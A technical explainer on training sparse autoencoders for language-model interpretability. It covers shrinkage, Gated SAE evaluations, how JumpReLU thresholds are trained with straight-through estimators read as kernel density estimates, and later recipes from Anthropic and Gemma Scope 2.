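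An SAE with a γ near 1 can still be poor. One baseline at layer 27 of the residual stream has a γ of 1.022 but recovers only 47% of the loss. Another, at layer 20, has a γ of 2.179, so its reconstructions are more than twice as long as they should be, and over 90% of its latents are dead. γ reflects any error of overall scale, and the L1 penalty is only one cause of such errors.

### Better magnitudes are only part of it

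A quick calculation suggests that curing shrinkage is not what makes the Gated SAE reconstruct better. Multiplying reconstructions by 1/γ reduces the squared error by (1/γ − 1)² times their mean squared length. For the baseline, with a γ of 0.879, that factor is (0.138)², or about 2%. Correcting each latent separately could reduce the error more, because γ averages over latents that may be off by different amounts.

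Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested that stronger correction on GELU-1L. They froze all the weights of trained baselines of the same width as their Gated SAEs, then learned a rescaling factor and a shift for each latent, which they applied to its pre-activation before computing its magnitude. The result has the same architecture as a Gated SAE, but its encoder and decoder directions come from ordinary L1 training.

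This "rescale and shift" version removed the shrinkage but improved loss recovered only a little, so most of the gap to the Gated SAEs remained. The paper concludes that Gated SAEs also learn better encoder and decoder directions.

Results from other correction methods fit this reading. When Wright and Sharkey fine-tuned trained SAEs in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, adjusting the scales or the decoder brought the reconstructions much closer to full length, though some shortfall remained in five layers. They suggested that the encoder might be missing some features, which a decoder cannot recover. Fine-tuning the encoder as well did not solve the problem, because it made far more latents fire. Even when Gao and colleagues found the best strengths separately for every input, they closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK SAEs. Similar refinement did close most of the reconstruction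 gap in Bal's toy network.

Shrinkage could still explain some of the difference in directions. An SAE that is pushed to keep its activations small throughout training may learn different features from one that is not, and rescaling the activations afterward will not change which features it learned. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) suggests this as one possible reason why ReLU and TopK SAEs behave differently on interpretability benchmarks, but does not test it.

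### Comparing the dictionaries alone

The rescale-and-shift test does not show whether the encoder or the decoder is responsible. To examine the decoder alone, Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the trained encoders with gradient pursuit, a search algorithm that chooses the activations. It starts with nothing active. At each step it adds the decoder direction that best matches the part of the input still unexplained, then adjusts the strengths of all the directions chosen so far. It stops when it reaches the allowed L0. Gradient pursuit is much slower than an encoder but finds better combinations. Because both designs use the same algorithm, any remaining difference comes from their dictionaries, the sets of decoder directions.

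Gated dictionaries did slightly better at most levels of L0. The best baseline dictionary was about as good as the best Gated one, but it came from an SAE with an L0 of about 99 in normal use, compared with about 20 for the Gated SAE. Baseline dictionaries trained with a weak penalty generally beat those trained with a strong one, even when the search algorithm could use only ten directions.

The encoders differed more. Replacing the encoder with the search algorithm improved reconstructions much less for a Gated SAE than for a baseline, so the Gated encoder was already closer to the best its dictionary allowed. The baseline's larger shortfall remained after the rescale-and-shift correction, so shrinkage alone does not explain it.

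The two tests suggest that Gated SAEs learn better directions as well as better magnitudes, and most of the benefit probably comes from the encoder. But neither test shows that the encoder's *directions* improved. The rescale-and-shift version froze both the baseline's directions and its rule for when each latent fires. A Gated SAE can move that threshold without distorting its magnitudes, so some of the unexplained gap could come from better thresholds on much the same directions.

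### Would pruning do as well?

Rajamanoharan and colleagues raise a version of this objection themselves. Baseline SAEs tend to have many latents that fire very weakly. Each adds as much to L0 as a strong one but contributes little to the reconstruction. A Gated SAE can shut such latents off with its threshold. Setting every activation below some cut-off to zero would do roughly the same for a trained baseline, with almost no extra work. This might close part of the gap, but the paper does not include that experiment.

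Gao and colleagues later tried something close to it by replacing the activation function of trained ReLU SAEs with TopK, or with a JumpReLU that had one fixed threshold. Training with a weak L1 penalty and pruning afterwards sometimes worked better than reaching the same L0 with a stronger penalty. A standard SAE's usual frontier therefore understates what its weights can do, so the objection has some merit. The result also fits the finding that weak penalties produce better baseline dictionaries. But Gao and colleagues did not compare the pruned ReLU SAEs with Gated ones, so we still don't know how much pruning affects the Gated SAE's lead. I suspect it narrows the lead without removing it, because the remaining activations are still shrunken.

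More recent evidence also suggests that the activation function matters a great deal. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) replaces the activation function in trained SAEs with a curve whose shape can be learned. For a ReLU SAE, this lowered the squared error from 2.60 to 1.69. Fine-tuning the same SAE without replacing its ReLU lowered the error only to 2.54, so the new function accounts for 93% of the gain. For JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, which already have a way to cut off weak activations, the learned curve lowered the error by only 0.02 to 0.05.

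This is in slight tension with the claim that correcting a trained ReLU SAE achieves little. But a flexible curve can change which latents have an effect, as well as rescale and shift them. The share of live latents rose from 76.2% to 99.9% in the ReLU experiment, so the improvement did not come only from correcting the strengths of latents that already fired.

### Are the latents easier to interpret?

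These measures don't show whether people can make sense of the latents, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this on 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B, half from each design. Five people rated the Pythia latents and seven rated the Gemma ones. The raters read text on which each latent fired, without knowing which kind of SAE the latent came from, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it had an explanation.

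The analysis scored these answers 2, 1 and 0 and compared Gated and baseline latents that shared a rater, model, layer and site. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A one-sided test of whether Gated latents were more interpretable gave p = 0.060 overall, 0.15 for Pythia and 0.13 for Gemma.

This is decent evidence that Gated latents are not much worse, though it is too weak to show that they are better, so "comparable" is a fair description. The possibility that they were worse was the more pressing concern, because an SAE might have gained accuracy by using latents that nobody could understand.

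Gated latents scored 0.40 higher on MLP outputs (p = .003), but there was almost no difference on attention outputs or the residual stream. The MLP difference could be real, but it comes from splitting a small study into three parts, and I would want to see it repeated before relying on it.

Each rater was one of the paper's authors or a colleague of theirs, and the raters sometimes disagreed. They judged each latent mainly by the text on which it fired most strongly, but the gate makes its biggest difference to weak activations, so the study may have largely missed the cases where the two designs differ most.

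Latents that are easy to explain are not necessarily useful. *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* provides some evidence on usefulness, from a task where a language model must work out who receives something in a sentence about two people. The experimenters edited the model's activations through SAE latents to change its answer. Gated SAEs beat standard ones "across the board" at this, and SAEs with better sparsity and loss recovered generally allowed better edits. The Gated SAE's advantage on this task therefore extended beyond reconstruction, though the task is narrow and the SAEs were trained on text from it.

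## Training a threshold that has no gradient

Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the JumpReLU SAE in July 2024, three months after the Gated SAE. It drops the gate pathway, the auxiliary loss and the L1 penalty. What remains is a standard SAE with a single encoder, except that a JumpReLU replaces the ReLU and each latent has its own learned threshold θ. The loss has two terms:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂(f(x))‖² + λ ‖f(x)‖₀

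The second term is λ times the number of active latents, however strongly they fire. L1 was a substitute for this penalty. Latent i is active exactly when its pre-activation z_i exceeds its threshold θ_i, so the count is the sum of H(z_i − θ_i) over all latents, where H is the step function. The threshold therefore appears in the loss only inside step functions, once in the penalty and once in the JumpReLU.

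### Flat on every input, sloped on average

Suppose a latent has a decoder direction of length one, and an input contains only that latent's feature, at strength 0.58. Suppose also that the encoder measures the strength correctly, so the pre-activation is 0.58, and that λ is 0.04. If θ is below 0.58, the latent fires, the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 0.04. If θ is above 0.58, the latent doesn't fire and the loss is 0.58², or about 0.34. The loss is therefore constant on each side of θ = 0.58 and jumps at that point. At θ = 0.5, a small change in θ doesn't change the loss, so the derivative is zero.

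A second input with a strength of 0.45 has its cliff at 0.45. The average loss over the two inputs has both cliffs, each half as high. Over a million inputs, the average has a million tiny cliffs and looks like a smooth curve. Over the whole distribution of inputs, the average is smooth, as long as the pre-activations are spread out smoothly. This average is the expected loss, which training is meant to minimize.

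Gradient descent normally gets the slope of the expected loss by averaging the slopes for individual inputs. This fails for the threshold because each input's loss is constant except where it jumps, so the individual slopes average to zero. The expected loss still varies with the threshold because the jumps occur at different thresholds for different inputs, and the individual slopes don't capture those jumps.

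### The slope of the expected loss

Suppose we raise θ by a tiny amount δ. Nothing changes except on inputs whose pre-activation lies between θ and θ + δ. If p(θ) is the probability density of the latent's pre-activations at θ, these inputs make up a share p(θ)δ of the total. On each of them the latent falls silent, which saves λ but gives up whatever reduction in squared error the latent was providing. Call that reduction B. The slope is then

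dE[L]/dθ = ( E[B | z = θ] − λ ) · p(θ)

where E[B | z = θ] is the average of B over inputs whose pre-activation sits exactly at the threshold. When the latent is worth more than λ on these borderline inputs, the slope is positive and gradient descent lowers the threshold to let more of them through. When it is worth less, the threshold rises. The density affects how steep the slope is but not its sign, although a threshold in a region with no pre-activations at all has no slope and stays where it is.

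To find B, let d be the latent's decoder direction, again of length one, and let r be the part of x that the decoder's offset and the other active latents leave unexplained. If the latent is silent, the squared error is ‖r‖². If it fires at strength θ, the error is

‖r − θd‖² = ‖r‖² − 2θ d·r + θ²

so B = 2θ d·r − θ². Firing helps only if the unexplained part extends more than θ/2 along d. Otherwise the latent overshoots by so much that silence would be better.

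Rajamanoharan and colleagues write this more compactly as 2θ d·(x − x̂), where d·(x − x̂) is the projection of the SAE's actual error onto d. Exactly at the threshold, this projection is d·r if the latent is inactive and d·r − θ if it is active. They define H(0) as 1/2, which gives the midpoint, d·r − θ/2. Multiplying that by 2θ gives B.

### Estimating the slope from a batch

A training batch almost never contains a pre-activation exactly equal to θ, so we have to estimate the slope from inputs that come close. Statisticians have a standard tool for this called kernel density estimation. To estimate the density of some quantity at a point y from N samples, the simplest version counts the samples within ε/2 of y, then divides by N and by the width of the window, ε. More generally,

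p̂(y) = (1/Nε) Σ K( (y − y_α)/ε )

where α runs over the samples and K, the kernel, is a bump centred on zero with total area one. The simple counting version uses a rectangle, which is 1 between −1/2 and 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. The width ε is called the bandwidth.

If each sample also has a number g_α, multiplying each term of the sum by g_α gives an estimate of E[g | y] · p(y), the average of g at y times the density at y. The slope of the expected loss has this form, with g equal to the latent's benefit minus λ.

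One could code this estimator by hand. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead get it from ordinary backpropagation by means of a straight-through estimator (STE). In the forward pass, the SAE uses the true JumpReLU and the true step function. In the backward pass, the software replaces their derivatives with respect to θ, which are zero almost everywhere, with two substitutes:

JumpReLU_θ(z): −(θ/ε) · K( (z − θ)/ε )

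H(z − θ): −(1/ε) · K( (z − θ)/ε )

When the threshold θ rises past an input's pre-activation, the JumpReLU's output drops by about θ and the step function's output drops by 1. The substitute derivatives spread each drop evenly over a window of width ε.

The chain rule does the rest. The derivative of the squared error with respect to the latent's activation is −2 d·(x − x̂). Multiplying by the first substitute gives 2θ d·(x − x̂) · K/ε. The penalty contributes −λ · K/ε through the second. Averaged over a batch, the total is

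(1/Nε) Σ ( 2θ d·(x_α − x̂_α) − λ ) · K( (z_α − θ)/ε )

The substitute derivatives are wrong for every individual input, but their average is a weighted kernel estimate of the slope.

Each input in the batch falls on one side of the threshold, so its error is computed with the latent either fully on or fully off, not at the midpoint between the two. This makes the estimate of the benefit B too high by about θ² for inputs just below the threshold and too low by the same amount for inputs just above it. The overestimates and underestimates cancel as long as the window contains similar numbers of both.

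### A batch of four inputs

Let θ = 0.5, ε = 0.2 and λ = 0.04, and suppose a batch has four inputs, each containing only this latent's feature. The window runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Pre-activation | In the window? | Latent fires? | Error along d | 2θ × error | Minus λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | yes | no | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.58 | yes | yes | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 0.9 | no | yes | 0 | not counted | not counted |
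| 0.2 | no | no | 0.2 | not counted | not counted |

The two counted values add up to 0.37. Dividing by Nε = 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 gives a slope of about +0.46, so gradient descent lowers the threshold.

A direct calculation gives a similar result. Lowering θ from 0.5 to 0.4 would make the latent fire on the first input, which removes a squared error of 0.45², or about 0.20, and adds a sparsity penalty of 0.04. The average loss over the four inputs falls by about 0.041. The estimated slope gives a fall of 0.046.

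The input at 0.9 has no influence, even though silencing the latent there would do more damage than on any other input. This is correct, because no small change in θ would silence it.

### Where the threshold settles

For an isolated latent like this one, the unexplained part of a borderline input extends exactly θ along d, so B = 2θ² − θ² = θ². The slope of the expected loss is then

(θ² − λ) · p(θ)

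This slope is zero at θ = √λ, which is 0.2 when λ = 0.04. Above that point the slope is positive and the threshold falls, and below it the threshold rises, so it settles there. This makes sense because leaving out a feature of strength z adds z² to the loss as squared error, while including it adds λ, so including it gives a lower loss only if z is greater than √λ.

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the same rule without learned thresholds. It considers the general problem of finding sparse strengths for a fixed list of directions, and works out what one step of a standard algorithm does under an L0 or L1 penalty. The L0 penalty leads to a JumpReLU with threshold √(2λ), and the L1 penalty leads to a function that subtracts λ from every strength and sets negative results to zero. The paper uses half the squared error, so with the full squared error used here, the threshold becomes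 √λ and the amount subtracted becomes λ/2. In signal processing, the two operations are called hard and soft thresholding.

The same λ means different things in the two penalties, so a fair comparison should give both the same cut-off. For a cut-off of 0.2, the L0 penalty needs λ = 0.04 and the L1 penalty needs λ = 0.4:

| True strength | Output with L0 penalty | Output with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
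| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Both remove the weakest feature. The L0 penalty leaves the others untouched, while the L1 penalty subtracts 0.2 from each of them.

In a real SAE, some of a latent's borderline pre-activations are false positives caused by other features. Suppose the latent's feature is present, at strength θ, on a share q of the borderline inputs, and the other latents already reconstruct the rest fully. Firing reduces the squared error by θ² when the feature is present and increases it by θ² when it is absent, so the average benefit is (2q − 1)θ². The threshold settles where this benefit equals λ, at θ = √(λ/(2q − 1)), which is higher than √λ. If most borderline firings are false positives, the benefit is negative and the threshold rises even when λ is zero.

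For the noisy feature from the first section, false alarms outnumber correct firings at every level from 0 up to about 1.17. If other latents explained the interference, reconstruction error would push the threshold up to that point even without a sparsity penalty. The squared error therefore also trains detection, which it could not do through the hard gate in the naive Gated loss.

### Choosing the bandwidth

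The bandwidth ε affects only how well training estimates the slope, not what the SAE computes. A wide window includes inputs far from the threshold, which may not resemble the borderline ones, while a narrow window includes so few inputs that the estimate is noisy. The lecture notes *Selected Topics in Statistical Computing* (2020) show that in ordinary kernel density estimation, the bias grows with the square of the bandwidth and the variance is roughly proportional to 1/(Nε).

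*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that when ε is too large, SAEs are sparse enough but reconstruct less well than they could. When ε is too small, the noise stops the thresholds from training, and the SAEs fail to become sparse. After trying a range of values at several layers and sites, Lieberum and colleagues chose 0.001 for activations scaled to a mean squared length of one, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues had done.

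Noise is a problem at this setting because few inputs fall in the window. If a latent's pre-activations have a density of 1 at its threshold, about four inputs in a batch of 4,096 fall in the window. At a density of 0.01, the threshold gets one informative input about every 25 batches.

The isolated latent also shows how a wide window introduces bias. Suppose pre-activations are evenly spread near the threshold. The silent inputs in the window have an average strength of θ − ε/4, not θ, so the estimated slope is on average

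(θ² − θε/4 − λ) · p(θ)

With ε = 0.2 and λ = 0.04, the threshold settles at about 0.227 instead of the correct 0.2. With ε = 0.001, it is off by only about 0.0001. The bias here is proportional to ε rather than ε² because the latent's error jumps at the threshold, and the textbook ε² result assumes a smooth function.

In this example, a wide window makes the latent too selective, which matches the direction of the bias that Lieberum and colleagues report. But if the density falls steeply around the threshold, the window contains more silent inputs than active ones, and the latent can end up not selective enough. The example therefore can't fully explain their result.

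The shape of the kernel matters much less than its width. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried triangular, Gaussian and Epanechnikov kernels (the last is an upside-down parabola) at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and got nearly the same sparsity–fidelity curves as with the rectangle. They suspect there are more principled ways to choose the width ε, since statisticians have methods for selecting bandwidths automatically.

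### Earlier versions of the same ideas

Bengio, Léonard and Courville coined the term "straight-through estimator" in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), for a trick they credit to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The network applies a hard threshold in the forward pass, and the backward pass treats the threshold as if it had copied its input. They called this "clearly a biased estimator", but said it has the right sign when there is only one layer of such neurons.

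Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, asked why following a substitute gradient should reduce the loss. They studied a small two-layer network with on-or-off hidden units and normally distributed inputs. They proved that if the substitute derivative is that of a ReLU, or of a ReLU with a ceiling, the average substitute gradient correlates positively with the gradient of the expected loss, so following it reduces that loss. Training with Hinton's original substitute can be unstable near some local minima.

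The kernel interpretation gives a stronger guarantee for a JumpReLU threshold. With the other parameters held fixed, the estimate approaches the true slope as the batches grow, provided ε shrinks slowly enough that the number of samples in the window keeps increasing. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe Yin and colleagues' work as related but note that it does not make the connection to kernel density estimation.

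Training directly on L0 also has a precedent. In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) penalised the number of nonzero weights in a network. They attached a random gate to each weight, which made the expected loss smooth, and trained the probabilities that the gates were open. They considered an STE but rejected it because of its bias. Training a JumpReLU SAE also involves differentiating an expected loss, but the expectation is over the inputs, which already vary, so it needs no added randomness.

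*Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features* (Konda, Memisevic and Krueger, 2014) made much the same complaint about ReLU autoencoders that Rajamanoharan and colleagues made a decade later. Its TRec function also separated detection from magnitude, but Konda and colleagues did not learn the threshold. They set it to 1.0 for every unit in most experiments, trained without a sparsity penalty, and removed the threshold at test time.

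In *JumpReLU*, Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019) swapped the same function into already trained image classifiers to block small signals planted by an attacker. They used one threshold for the whole network and chose it by checking accuracy on validation data, so they did not need a gradient for it.

The closest predecessor is *ProLU* (Taggart, 2024), which appeared a few months before the JumpReLU SAE. It gives each SAE latent its own learned threshold and trains it with an STE, but keeps an L1 penalty. Its substitute derivative is nonzero whenever the latent fires, however far the input is above the threshold, and zero otherwise. With a threshold at 0.5, an input at 0.9 would therefore help to move the threshold but one at 0.45 would not, so the derivative does not estimate the slope at the threshold. Taggart found by experiment that these gradients worked and later derived them from an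 STE, but remained unsure why they worked.

### The original training recipe

The threshold must stay positive, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues train its logarithm and exponentiate it in the forward pass. They start every threshold at 0.001, so the JumpReLU is almost a plain ReLU at first. An isolated latent would keep this threshold only if λ were one millionth.

Thresholds can move slowly. The optimiser, Adam, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so the logarithm of θ changes by at most about the learning rate per step on average. At the learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵, raising a threshold from 0.001 to 0.1 takes at least about 66,000 steps. This is a small part of a run on 8 billion tokens, which has almost two million steps.

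These settings depend on the scale of the activations. If all activations became ten times larger, θ and ε would need to be ten times larger, and λ a hundred times larger because the penalty it multiplies is traded off against a squared error. Lieberum et al. note that activation lengths can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so they and Rajamanoharan et al. divide the activations at each site by a constant that makes their mean squared length one. After training, one can build this constant into the SAE's weights so that the SAE works on the original activations.

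With this normalisation, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that starting values of 0.001 worked for models from one layer up to Gemma 2 9B. Suitable values depend on the data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, follows the original procedure but sets both the initial threshold and the bandwidth to 1.0. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) starts its thresholds at 0.5. The method itself has changed less. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which trains SAEs on medical text, uses the same two substitute derivatives, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same loss for SAEs on the Qwen3 language models.

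The rest of the recipe is fairly conventional:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 4,096 activations |
| Learning rate | rises from 10% of its final value over the first 1,000 steps |
| λ | rises from zero in a straight line over the first 10,000 steps |
| Adam momentum (β₁) | 0, slightly better than higher values |
| Encoder at the start | transpose of the decoder, then trained separately |
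| Decoder columns | held at length one |

The last setting is carried over from L1 training. An L0 penalty does not need it, because rescaling a latent does not change L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues later found that removing the constraint did not affect the sparsity–fidelity curves, though they had not fully explored the consequences. One possible consequence is that the scale of a latent's pre-activations could change, making a fixed ε a wider or narrower window relative to them.

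The same substitute derivatives also work with other penalties based on L0. For example, Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the penalty with

λ ( ‖f(x)‖₀ / L0_target − 1 )²

which raises thresholds when an input activates too many latents and lowers them when it activates too few. The trained SAEs ended up close to their target L0, with about the same trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as before. This makes it possible to choose L0 in advance, as with a TopK SAE, instead of finding the right λ by trial and error.

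### Two details in the pseudo-code

The published pseudo-code differs from the equations in how it computes the sparsity penalty. The equations apply the step function to the pre-activations, but the pseudo-code applies it to the activations after the JumpReLU. Both give the same count of active latents, but their gradients differ. In the pseudo-code, an input just below the threshold has an activation of zero, which is normally far outside the window, so the penalty's gradient comes only from the upper half of the window. The gradient is then about half as large as it should be, and the threshold of an isolated latent with λ = 0.04 would settle near 0.14 instead of 0.2. This does little harm if one tunes λ by trial and error, but it matters when comparing values of λ between implementations.

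The other detail concerns thresholds below ε/2, for which the window extends below zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues apply a ReLU to the pre-activations before the JumpReLU, which does not change the output but turns negative pre-activations into zeros. Those zeros fall inside the window when θ is below ε/2, so as the code is written, every input with a negative pre-activation counts towards the threshold's gradient, although they say the ReLU prevents this. The penalty's share of that gradient pushes the threshold up, so in practice the ReLU may tend to keep thresholds from staying below ε/2.

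### What the encoder does not learn from the penalty

The L0 penalty gives a gradient only to the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder learn only from reconstruction error, as they do in a TopK SAE.

The encoder also affects which latents fire. Increasing a latent's encoder bias pushes more of its pre-activations over the threshold, just as lowering θ does, so the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the encoder includes a term from inputs crossing the threshold. This separation omits that term, because the substitute derivatives apply only to θ. The encoder gets the ordinary derivative of the JumpReLU, which is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, so an input on which a latent is inactive contributes nothing to the gradient of that latent's encoder weights.

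For the encoder bias, the missing term is the negative of the loss gradient with respect to the threshold, so it vanishes once the threshold has settled. The missing term for the encoder direction may not vanish. Firing may lower the loss on some borderline inputs and not on others. Turning the encoder direction towards the first group would then reduce the loss, but moving the threshold can only admit or exclude more inputs from both groups.

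There is a little evidence that this matters. In comments on *ProLU*, Taggart recalled that applying the STE to the threshold alone performed significantly worse than applying it to the pre-activation as well. That test used a different substitute derivative and an L1 penalty, so the result may not carry over to the JumpReLU SAE.

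## Revised recipes for training thresholds

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained each of their JumpReLU SAEs on 8 billion tokens, but people with smaller training budgets have had trouble with the method. One researcher reported that L0 barely fell for about the first billion tokens, that raising λ seemed to have no effect during that time, and that the method never worked on a toy model. Later recipes keep the JumpReLU but change how the thresholds are trained.

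### Why L0 falls slowly

At the start of training, the thresholds are just above zero, so nearly half of all latents fire on a typical input, or about 60,000 in an SAE with 131,072 latents. The L0 penalty can lower this number only by raising thresholds, because only the thresholds receive a gradient from it.

Most pre-activations lie close to zero, so each threshold's window contains many of them at first and fewer as the threshold rises. When their density in the window is 0.01, only about one batch in 25 contains an informative input.

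The Adam optimiser partly compensates for this by rescaling gradients, so a gradient that appears in one batch out of 25 produces a step five times the usual size. The threshold still moves at a fifth of its top speed, so the climb from 0.001 to 0.1 takes about 330,000 steps instead of about 66,000. At 4,096 inputs per step, that is 1.3 billion tokens. This is a rough estimate because real densities change during training, but it is close to the delay in the complaint.

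### Anthropic's recipe

Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) described in *Circuits Updates* how Anthropic trains JumpReLU SAEs. They asked readers to treat the post like preliminary results from a colleague at a lab meeting, and said they had not extensively tested each choice separately.

Their loss has three terms:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ_S Σ tanh( c f_i ‖d_i‖ ) + λ_P Σ ReLU( θ_i − z_i ) ‖d_i‖

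Here z_i is a latent's pre-activation, f_i its activation, θ_i its threshold and ‖d_i‖ the length of its decoder column. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the middle term is a smooth approximation of L0. An earlier note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread proposed a tanh penalty for SAEs. The last term is the pre-activation loss, which acts on inactive latents.

The default settings are c = 4, ε = 2, λ_P = 3 × 10⁻⁶ and λ_S = 20, with λ_S increasing linearly from zero over the whole run. The learning rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁴, and each batch has 32,768 inputs.

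Conerly and colleagues use a window width ε of 2 and Rajamanoharan and colleagues use 0.001, but the two recipes scale their data differently. The first scales activations to an average length of √n, where n is the number of dimensions, and the second scales them to a mean squared length of one. For n = 4,096, an ε of 2 corresponds to about 0.03 on the second scale, so the first recipe's window is about 31 times as wide. Its batches are also eight times as large, so at the same density, each threshold gets about 250 times as many informative inputs per step.

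The recipe also places pre-activations inside the window at the start of training. Conerly and colleagues train the logarithm of each threshold and start it at 0.1, which, read literally, puts θ at about 1.1 and the window between 0.1 and 2.1. They then choose each latent's encoder bias so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs, where m is the number of latents. The encoder weights start very small. With 131,072 latents and n = 4,096, pre-activations initially vary by only about 0.02 around their average, so practically all of them fall inside the window and every threshold can learn from nearly every input.

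Lieberum and colleagues found that large bandwidths made reconstructions worse, and the bandwidth Conerly and colleagues chose may do the same. Conerly and colleagues did not publish a comparison of bandwidths, so it is unclear how much their choice reduces accuracy.

Conerly and colleagues say that they let the gradient flow through the straight-through estimator to all parameters, not just the thresholds, but their formulas change less than this suggests. The derivative of the JumpReLU with respect to its pre-activation is still the ordinary one. The encoder gets a gradient from the sparsity penalty because the penalty uses tanh, which has a slope, instead of an exact count, which does not. A pre-activation just below the threshold still gives the encoder no gradient from the reconstruction or sparsity terms.

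Rajamanoharan said in an online discussion that his team had also tried substitute derivatives for the other parameters, and that this worked less well than using them only for the thresholds. This may not contradict Anthropic's experience, because the printed formulas contain no such derivative for the encoder, and the penalties and bandwidths also differ.

### Does the tanh penalty shrink activations?

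Any penalty that rises with activation strength could bring shrinkage back. How much depends on its slope. For a decoder column of length one and c = 4, the slope is 4(1 − tanh²(4f)):

| Activation f | Penalty (before λ_S) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.380 | 3.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.762 | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.964 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.9993 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 1.0000 | 0.000002 |

An L1 penalty has the same slope everywhere. The tanh penalty presses hard on weak activations and hardly at all on strong ones.

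The penalty shrinks an isolated latent's activation by half of λ_S times the slope. With λ_S at 20, that is about 0.05 for an activation of 1. But each firing also adds about 20 to the loss, so firing lowers the total loss only when the activation is above √20, or about 4.5, where the slope is below 10⁻¹⁴. At the end of training, then, the penalty should cause essentially no shrinkage in latents strong enough to lower the loss.

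The penalty causes some shrinkage early in training. One percent of the way through the run, λ_S is 0.2, and firing lowers the total loss only for activations of about 0.45 or more. The penalty would reduce an activation of 0.45 to about 0.38, which is 16% too low. The shrinkage fades as λ_S rises and the weakest activations drop out. Conerly and colleagues did not report a measurement of shrinkage, so these figures come only from the formula.

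The tanh penalty's sparsity pressure on a threshold comes almost entirely from inputs in the lower half of the threshold's window, where the latent is silent. Backpropagation multiplies the penalty's slope at the latent's current activation by the JumpReLU's substitute derivative. That slope is 4 for a silent latent, whose activation is 0, and about 0.0001 for a latent firing at 1.5. This assumes that the code omits the absolute value that Conerly and colleagues write around f. Most software sets the derivative of an absolute value at zero to zero, which would remove the pressure from silent latents. If pre-activations are evenly spread across the window, the total pressure is 2θ times what an exact count of active latents would give, or about 2.2 times at θ = 1.1. As a result, λ_S does not act on thresholds as a fixed penalty per active latent, and its values are not comparable with those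 of λ in the original recipe.

### The pre-activation loss

The reconstruction and sparsity losses give no gradient to a latent that never fires, except to its threshold θ when some pre-activations z fall in the window around θ. The pre-activation loss adds a gradient that raises z and lowers θ whenever z is below θ, at a rate that doesn't depend on the distance between them.

Conerly and colleagues' formula has the activation f_i where the version above has the pre-activation z_i. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) uses the recipe with z_i, which also fits the name. An inactive latent's activation is zero, so the version with f_i would lower its threshold and shorten its decoder column but would not move its encoder towards the data.

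The coefficient can be small because the loss acts on a latent whenever it is inactive, which is nearly always for most latents. Conerly and colleagues advise scaling it down from the other coefficients by roughly the fraction of inputs on which a typical latent fires. Useful latents get much larger gradients from reconstruction, so the loss mainly affects latents that get no other gradient. Conerly and colleagues found the loss "extremely helpful" in reducing dead latents.

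### Which change matters most?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest that the recipe fixes the slow start. They trained SAEs on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. With only 15 million samples, L0 responded to the sparsity coefficient, and it stayed near the correct value of 11 over a wide range of coefficients.

They credit Anthropic's method for this, but the data may partly explain it. If a latent's pre-activations form two groups, one for "feature absent" and one for "feature present", with few values in between, any threshold in the gap gives nearly the same L0. Real language models probably have fewer clean gaps, so L0 may be less stable there.

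The results also do not show that the tanh penalty or the pre-activation loss is necessary. *SynthSAEBench* got good results on artificial data with the original L0 penalty, after raising the initial threshold and the bandwidth from 0.001 to 1.0. Its activations have an average length of 28, so both settings are about 0.035 on the original scale, close to Anthropic's bandwidth of 0.03. The benchmark's SAEs trained on only 200 million samples and had few dead latents.

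Two recipes with different penalties both work with a window 30 to 35 times as wide as the original, so the narrow window is the most likely cause of the problem, at least on artificial data. None of these papers includes a proper test, which would change one setting at a time on the same language model.

### Aiming for a chosen L0

Rajamanoharan and colleagues' target-L0 penalty, λ(L0/L0* − 1)², needs a different λ for each target L0*, because its strength depends on the target. When L0 is twice the target, activating one more latent raises the penalty by about 2λ/L0*, which is 0.2λ for a target of 10 but only 0.02λ for a target of 100.

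McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, removed this dependence. For their SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 models, they replaced the linear penalty of the first Gemma Scope with

λ (2/L0*) (L0 − L0*)²

The slope with respect to L0 is 4λ(L0 − L0*)/L0*, which depends only on the relative distance between L0 and its target. The slope is the same for an SAE that is 50% over its target whether the target is 10 or 100, so the same λ can work for both.

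McDougall and colleagues say they chose the factor 2/L0* so that the gradient roughly matches the linear penalty's gradient, λ, when L0 is twice the target. The printed formula gives a gradient of 4λ at that point and reaches λ when L0 is 25% over the target. A factor of 1/(2L0*) would give the intended match, so the printed formula may contain an error. The discrepancy affects which λ to use, but not the reason for dividing by L0*.

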